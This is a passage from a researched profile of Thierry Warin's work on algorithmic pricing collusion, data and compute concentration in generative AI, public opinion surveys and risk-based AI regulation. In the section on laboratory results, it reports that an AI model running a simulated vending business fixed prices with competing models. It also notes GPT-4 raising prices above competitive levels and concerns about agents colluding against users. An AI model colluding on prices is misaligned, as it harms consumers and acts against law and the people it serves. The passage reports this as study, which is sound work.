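Marty and Warin thought it too early to rewrite antitrust law for self-learning software. They advised competition authorities to monitor markets for unusual price patterns and to require firms to keep records of their prices, as financial firms do with orders. Firms would have their algorithms certified before use and audited afterwards, an approach close to the risk-based regulation of AI on which Warin has also worked. If prices still looked unusual, the firm would have to explain them. They accepted that shifting the burden of proof would not establish why prices are high, and that publishing an algorithm could help rivals coordinate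 with it.

The worked example shows how hard such an audit could be. Each program, on its own, picks the price that has earned it the most. An auditor who tested it against a rival that prices at random would see it learn to price low and would approve it. The problem appears only when the auditor runs the program against a copy of itself.

### Sellers who share a developer

Competitors are most likely to run copies of the same program when they buy it from the same company. The 2023 paper had singled out shared pricing software as the case that might soon need new legislation. Marty and Warin (2025) examined that case in *Prévenir les risques de parallélisme de comportements par développeur commun*. They argue that in markets with few sellers, algorithms can push prices above the competitive level while staying beyond the reach of competition law, which generally allows firms to behave alike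 if they haven't agreed to. The risk grows as the software gets better at predicting and adapting.

The remedy in the title is a return to the New Competition Tool, a power that the European Commission considered in 2020 and then dropped as a separate law. It would have let the Commission investigate a market and impose changes without first proving that any firm had broken the rules. This suits the problem, since there may be no offence to prove. But it would also give a regulator wide powers over firms that have done nothing illegal, which is a reason to limit it to markets where the harm is clear.

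The 2025 policy note, written for a consultation by Canada's Competition Bureau, explains that if five retailers hire the same AI company, its model may train on data from all five and find the prices that maximize their joint profit, even if nobody intended it. Marty and Warin suggest narrower remedies, such as having developers keep each client's data and model separate and giving clients a duty to check. Authorities could require some randomness in prices, which would help in the worked example by breaking the link between the two sellers. They could also ban direct competitors from using the same provider, though this would be hard on small firms in markets with few good providers.

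Their evidence comes from two cases. In Lithuania, the operator of the Eturas travel booking system capped discounts at 3% and told agencies through the system. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that agencies that knew of the cap and did not object could be colluding illegally. In the United States, plaintiffs accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, of using competing landlords' private data to push rents up by 5% or more. RealPage agreed to restrictions on its use of such data in a settlement with the US Justice Department in November 2025. Both cases involve a central operator that passed on a rule or private data, so they are easier to prosecute than a case of two copies of a program whose prices happen to move together.

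In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) disputes that the law has a gap, arguing that US antitrust law already covers tacit collusion by algorithms because the reasons for tolerating it among human managers don't apply to software. If courts agreed, the case for a new instrument would be weaker, at least in the United States.

### Do laboratory results carry over?

The main objection to this research is that simulated markets are much simpler than real ones. Nazzini and Henderson (2024), in *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic "Collusion"*, take the risk seriously but complain of "woefully little empirical research" on how pricing algorithms behave. In a typical simulation, a few sellers use the same method and face stable demand. Calvano's programs also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, and a shop that changed its price every hour would take 57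 years to complete 500,000 rounds.

Marty and Warin partly address this with their claim about bandit algorithms, since a method that learns faster would have an effect sooner. Firms can also train their software in a simulation before they use it. But neither point shows that prices have risen in actual markets.

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Marty and Warin, citing a 2024 study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, put the rise in margins at around 5%. More tellingly, the study found that where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. A single adopter should have gained too if the software only helped each station understand its customers better. However, the researchers couldn't observe which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes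 in how stations set prices.

Their second piece of field evidence is weaker. Marty and Warin report that US online retailers with pricing algorithms charged more than those without, citing Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay. But Brown and MacKay found that the retailers with the fastest pricing technology had the lowest prices for identical products. In their model, slower rivals stop trying to undercut a firm that will respond at once, so prices rise across the market. This still supports concern about algorithms, but through a different mechanism.

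Language models weaken the objection about slow learning because they are already trained. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. Prices soon rose above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while running a simulated vending machine business, had fixed prices with competing models. Existing law would forbid such an explicit agreement between people. Both results come from simulations, and they don't show how often companies let such models set prices unsupervised.

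### Data and computing power in generative AI

In *Data and Computing Power* (2025), Marty and Warin applied their ideas about platforms to the companies that build generative AI. They asked whether the need for large, high-quality datasets and computing power would entrench the big technology companies or reshuffle the market. They also questioned the common belief that innovation is enough to keep markets competitive.

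In *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, Marty and Warin (2025) argue that data and computing power now matter more than talent or clever algorithms, and that only a few firms in a few countries can train the most advanced models. The two inputs reinforce each other because a company with more of both can train a better model, which attracts more users, whose activity provides more data.

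The figures on training costs and data centre locations come from other people's work. Training cost about $5 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and between $40 million and $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. According to one projection, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A 2025 study by Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu found suitable data centres in only 33 countries, 24 of which could train full-scale models. Of 132 major sites, 26 were in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. The EU leads by that count, which shows that the number of sites is a poor measure of computing power.

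The obvious counterexample is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable model drew wide attention in January 2025. Marty and Warin mistakenly call it "fictitious but plausible", though their own introduction treats it as real. They report a training cost of about $6 million, against $80–100 million for comparable models. The $6 million covers only the final training run of the underlying model, not earlier research. They respond mainly that large companies quickly copied DeepSeek's methods, and that cheaper AI increased demand for the data centres those companies own. This is plausible, but a method that everyone can copy also helps small firms get started.

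Alden Abbott and Satya Marar disagree more fundamentally in the Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2025). They argue that newcomers can get enough data from open sources and markets, and that ordinary antitrust cases can deal with abuses after they happen. They also think that forcing companies to share data would discourage them from collecting and improving it. The think tank cep finds in *Competition in Generative AI* that the development of foundation models has become more competitive, while the big cloud companies have largely kept their position. On that evidence, Marty and Warin's argument holds up better for computing power than for the models.

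Marty and Warin discuss how competition authorities could review mergers more closely and require dominant firms to give rivals access to essential data or computing power. They also want public computing facilities, shared datasets and support for open models. Governments could pool their resources, as European countries did for particle physics at CERN, but Marty and Warin doubt that public funding can keep up with spending by the largest American companies. They think the only feasible near-term course for many developing countries is to buy from several foreign suppliers and keep a smaller model in reserve in case one of them cuts off access.

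## OBVIA, the Global Partnership on AI and work on AI policy

Warin also works on AI policy outside competition law, partly through OBVIA, a network created in 2018. OBVIA's *État de la situation sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes its mission as providing independent analysis, early enough to guide decisions, of how AI and digital technology affect society.

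His best-documented work for OBVIA is a public opinion barometer on people's concerns about AI and digital technology and the benefits they see in them. CIRANO lists him on the project with Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin, Christophe Mondin, Lyse Langlois and Peter Szewczyk. De Marcellis-Warin, who heads CIRANO and teaches at Polytechnique Montréal, became OBVIA's scientific co-director in October 2023, according to CIRANO.

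It is unclear whether Warin holds a title at OBVIA. He is not in the credits of its 2026 report, but these list only the people who worked on it, so he may still be a member.

### The GPAI appointment and the Paris summit

On 27 November 2023, CIRANO announced that Warin had joined the experts of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) and would represent OBVIA there. He may have been appointed slightly earlier. GPAI is an intergovernmental initiative hosted by the OECD that brings together people from research, industry, government and civil society.

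It is also unclear which working group he joined. GPAI had four in 2022: responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialization. His research would fit any of them. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* presents its contents as the experts' personal opinions, not necessarily those of their home organizations, so even a report from his group would not establish OBVIA's position.

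Soon after Warin joined GPAI, it combined with the OECD's own work on AI at a summit in New Delhi in July 2024, forming a partnership of 44 countries (OECD, 2024). Three centres support its experts: CEIMIA in Montréal, the French computing institute Inria in Paris, and one in Tokyo. All three took part in an OECD side event on trustworthy AI in Paris that October, according to *Participation in the OECD Global Strategic Group* (2024), a notice from NICT, Japan's national communications research institute.

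Warin gave the opening keynote at another event in Paris during the AI summit of February 2025, "Science and Technology Initiatives to Foster Cooperation on AI… Time for Action", which Inria organized with CEIMIA, NICT and the OECD. Given those partners, he probably spoke as a GPAI expert. CIRANO (2025) describes him as one but does not report what he argued. On the same trip he met UNESCO staff to discuss open science and science diplomacy, and presented the Women in Data Science in Africa initiative.

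In 2023 Warin and four colleagues published a CIRANO report on diplomacy in the age of data science. In October 2024 he gave a private lecture on AI and "data diplomacy" to staff of the MRIF, Québec's ministry of international relations. CIRANO's *Thierry Warin gave a lecture to the MRIF teams on AI* (2024) describes data diplomacy as an emerging concept that is changing how diplomats work.

### What the public thinks of AI

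*Balancing risks and benefits* (Kouloukoui, De Marcellis-Warin and Warin, 2025) covers the same subject as the barometer. The study combined two surveys, of 1,013 people in 2018 and 1,000 in 2021, with about 7.5 million tweets from the same period, which the three researchers analysed with natural language processing. They also published a paper in 2025 describing a large dataset of tweets about AI.

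These are the main survey results:

| Subject | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Concern about changes in what jobs involve | 89% |
| Concern about privacy | 87% |
| Concern about cyber-attacks | 87% |
| Concern about services becoming less human | 86% |
| Concern about job losses | 82% |
| Acceptance of connected devices | 23% |
| Confidence in the government's handling of privacy | 13% |
| Confidence in the government's handling of cybersecurity | 12% |

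Concern stayed high throughout, and people became slightly more likely to see benefits such as technological progress and efficiency. Kouloukoui and colleagues conclude that governments need policies to deal with digital threats, and that a culture of responsibility would help people get the benefits of AI with less risk.

If 87% of respondents worry about privacy and 87% do not express confidence in how the government handles it, at least 74% must fall into both groups. Most people who want protection therefore do not express confidence in the institution that would have to provide it. A new law might not reassure them unless they can see someone enforcing it.

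The surveys are less informative about change. With random samples of about 1,000 people, a share near 50% can move by about four points between two surveys through chance alone, so a modest rise in perceived benefits could be partly noise. Both surveys also came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they record opinion before most people had used a chatbot that could write an essay or a computer program. That makes them a poor guide to current opinion, though still useful as a baseline.

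On Twitter, people also raised ethical concerns and the use of algorithms, which the study calls a "threat cloud". Tweets have an advantage over polls here because people write them without being given a list of worries. Someone who has never thought about AI and jobs may still tell a pollster that it is a concern.

But people who tweet about AI are not a random sample of the public, and collecting more tweets does not solve this. Suppose 60% of people are worried about AI and tweet about it twice as often as everyone else. Then 75% of the tweets come from worried people, whether the researcher collects a thousand or 7.5 million. Most tweets also come from a minority of users. In 2021, the Pew Research Center found that the most active quarter of adult Twitter users in the United States wrote 97% of all tweets by U.S. adults. Warin's 2014 report on big data had used failed election forecasts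 to make a similar point.

The tweets are therefore better evidence of which subjects come up than of how many people hold a view. The surveys are much better evidence of the latter, despite being thousands of times smaller.

### Regulating AI by risk

Warin's fullest statement on AI law is *Réglementer l'intelligence artificielle sur la base des risques. Perspectives économiques et éthiques* (2025), an article written with Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin and Frédéric Marty, his co-author on competition. They ask whether the European approach suits advanced forms of AI, and they support rules in proportion to the risk of each application. CIRANO's *Thierry Warin, Frédéric Marty and Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin publish an article* (2025) presents this risk-based approach as a way to protect people while supporting technological progress. Their article also covers accountability, fairness and whether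 the public will accept the technology.

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For example, a spam filter that makes a mistake once in 100 messages, where each mistake costs the user a dollar, has an expected harm of one cent per message. A loan-screening program that makes a mistake once in 1,000 cases, where each mistake costs the applicant $20,000, has an expected harm of $20 per case. The loan program therefore needs much stricter rules, even though it makes mistakes less often.

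In broad terms, the Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit decisions. It requires that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, and it places few new obligations on most other software. General-purpose models have no single use and fit this scheme badly, so the Act has separate rules for them. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

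De Marcellis-Warin, Marty and Warin add two qualifications as hypotheses. The first is that the precautionary principle is crucial for anticipating and reducing potentially catastrophic risks. The second is that regulation has to stay flexible and combine measures taken before harm occurs (ex ante) and after it (ex post).

#### Precaution

The precautionary principle allows a government to act against a serious danger before there is proof of it. Economists have a standard argument for doing so when a decision is hard to reverse. Suppose releasing a system now brings a benefit of 10 but has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 80. The expected value is 10 − 8 = 2, so release looks worthwhile. But suppose waiting a year lowers the benefit to 7 and reveals whether the system is dangerous. The developer then releases it only if it is safe, and the expected value is 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, so waiting is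 better.

If the developer could withdraw a dangerous system quickly and limit the loss to 10, releasing it now would be worth 10 − 1 = 9, and waiting would be a mistake. The argument therefore supports precaution only for AI systems whose harm would be permanent. It also depends on someone learning something during the delay. A pause without testing would only reduce the benefit.

Precaution and proportionality are in some tension. A regulator has to estimate risk to set rules in proportion to it, but the precautionary principle is mainly for cases where nobody can estimate the risk with confidence. A reasonable way to combine them is to use ordinary risk categories for familiar applications, such as loan screening, and reserve precaution for new systems that might cause very large harm. De Marcellis-Warin and colleagues apply their argument to generative AI and also to "conscious AI", for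 which the Act has no category. The pairing is odd, since generative AI is in wide use and nobody has shown that any AI system is conscious.

#### Rules before harm and liability after it

Rules set before a system's release and liability for harm afterwards have different weaknesses. A regulator may know less than the developer about what the system can do, and its rules may soon be out of date. Liability avoids this problem because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent it.

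Liability fails when the harm exceeds what the company can pay, as the economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984. Consider a company with assets of $100 million whose product has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of harm. The expected harm is $20 million, so spending $5 million on a measure that prevents it would benefit society. But the company can lose at most $100 million, so its own expected loss is only $1 million. It will not spend the $5 million unless a rule requires the measure in advance.

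This is a good reason to combine rules before release for the largest dangers with liability for the rest. Warin and Marty similarly recommended certifying pricing software before use and auditing it afterwards. Warin's interest in checks before release goes back at least to a 2020 article with de Marcellis-Warin, Marty and Eva Thelisson on ex ante evaluation and market manipulation by AI.

The AI Act, which the University of Ottawa describes as the world's first binding legislation on AI, took effect in August 2024. Its bans applied from February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Under that proposal, the delay could last until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until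 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The proposal supports the article's case for flexibility, although companies also need to know the rules in advance to prepare for them.

AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, make classification by use even harder because the same agent might book travel and move money. OBVIA's 2026 report warns that large numbers of interacting agents create risks that traditional governance can't easily predict or reduce, including collusion against users. A regulator would have to look at what an agent can do and which systems it can reach, as well as the purpose its developer declares.

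Another difficulty is that compliance costs could strengthen the companies whose control of data and computing power already worries Warin and Marty. If certification costs $1 million, a large technology company can easily pay, but a start-up may give up.

In 2025 Warin also published a paper with Anne-Marie Hubert, de Marcellis-Warin and Tania Saba on aligning sustainability disclosure standards with trustworthy AI governance, according to CIRANO. Many large companies already report on their environmental and social effects, so extending those reports to AI would probably be cheaper than starting a new system. However, disclosure is weaker than a safety requirement because it depends on investors or customers reacting to what they read.

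### Growth, government and work

Warin connects data with economic growth in a 2023 CIRANO paper whose French title translates as "Towards a data economy: reflections on raising the productivity of Québec's economy in the age of the data revolution". CIRANO's *Newsletter* (2023) lists him as the paper's only author. The same issue reports that Québec's finance ministry consulted experts, including CIRANO researchers, on how to close the wealth gap with the province's main trading partners. Warin's paper probably resulted from that consultation, since it appeared beside one by Pierre-Carl Michaud on the gap in living standards.

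Data can raise productivity because many organizations can use the same data at once, unlike a truck or a machine. One example is a network for sharing trade and transport data on the St. Lawrence, the subject of a 2021 report by Warin, Alain Dudoit and Molivann Panot. If a port, a railway and a trucking company each know only their own schedule, containers wait on the dock. Sharing the schedules could move more goods with the same equipment, if the companies trust each other with the data.

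He has also promoted AI as a tool for government. A 2018 book chapter of his on AI and national parliaments has a subtitle describing an industrial revolution in the service of laws. He and de Marcellis-Warin subtitled a 2020 chapter on evidence-based policy "AI and data analytics to the rescue", according to HEC Montréal. These titles are more optimistic than his later work on regulation, though wanting governments to use AI is compatible with wanting them to control it.

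His research on work has concentrated on skills. With Benoit Aubert, Simon Bourdeau, Thibault Sénegas and Jeremy Schneider, he assessed the digital skills that jobs in Québec and Canada involve. His EconPapers page lists versions of this report from 2023 and 2024. Another CIRANO project, with Aubert, Bourdeau and Geneviève Dufour, aims to measure basic digital skills formally. He also contributed to a 2022 comparison of AI ecosystems, intended to identify good ways to train people and pass on knowledge.

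This approach makes sense if AI mostly changes what people do in their jobs, because schools and employers then need to know which skills are missing. It is less useful if AI removes whole occupations, since teaching a clerk to use new software doesn't help much if the employer no longer needs clerks. The 82% of survey respondents who worried about job losses were concerned about that possibility, but their answers are not evidence of Warin's own view.

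### AI safety and extinction risk

No known interview or opinion piece from 2025 or 2026 gives Warin's view on mass unemployment, AI safety or human extinction, although he may well have expressed one. None of the papers that EconPapers lists for him has extinction risk as its stated subject. His closest known position, shared with de Marcellis-Warin and Marty, is that precaution is crucial against potentially catastrophic risks. This doesn't necessarily refer to extinction, since a catastrophe can fall far short of it, or imply that he considers the danger high.

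OBVIA's 2026 report covers the danger that an AI system's goals will depart from human values, and cites research that links greater autonomy with existential threats. It also discusses whether governments should consider moratoria, or limits on capability beyond which nobody should develop or deploy certain AI agents. Saba, Warin's co-author on AI governance, was the report's scientific director. Warin is not a credited contributor, so the report is not evidence of his own position.
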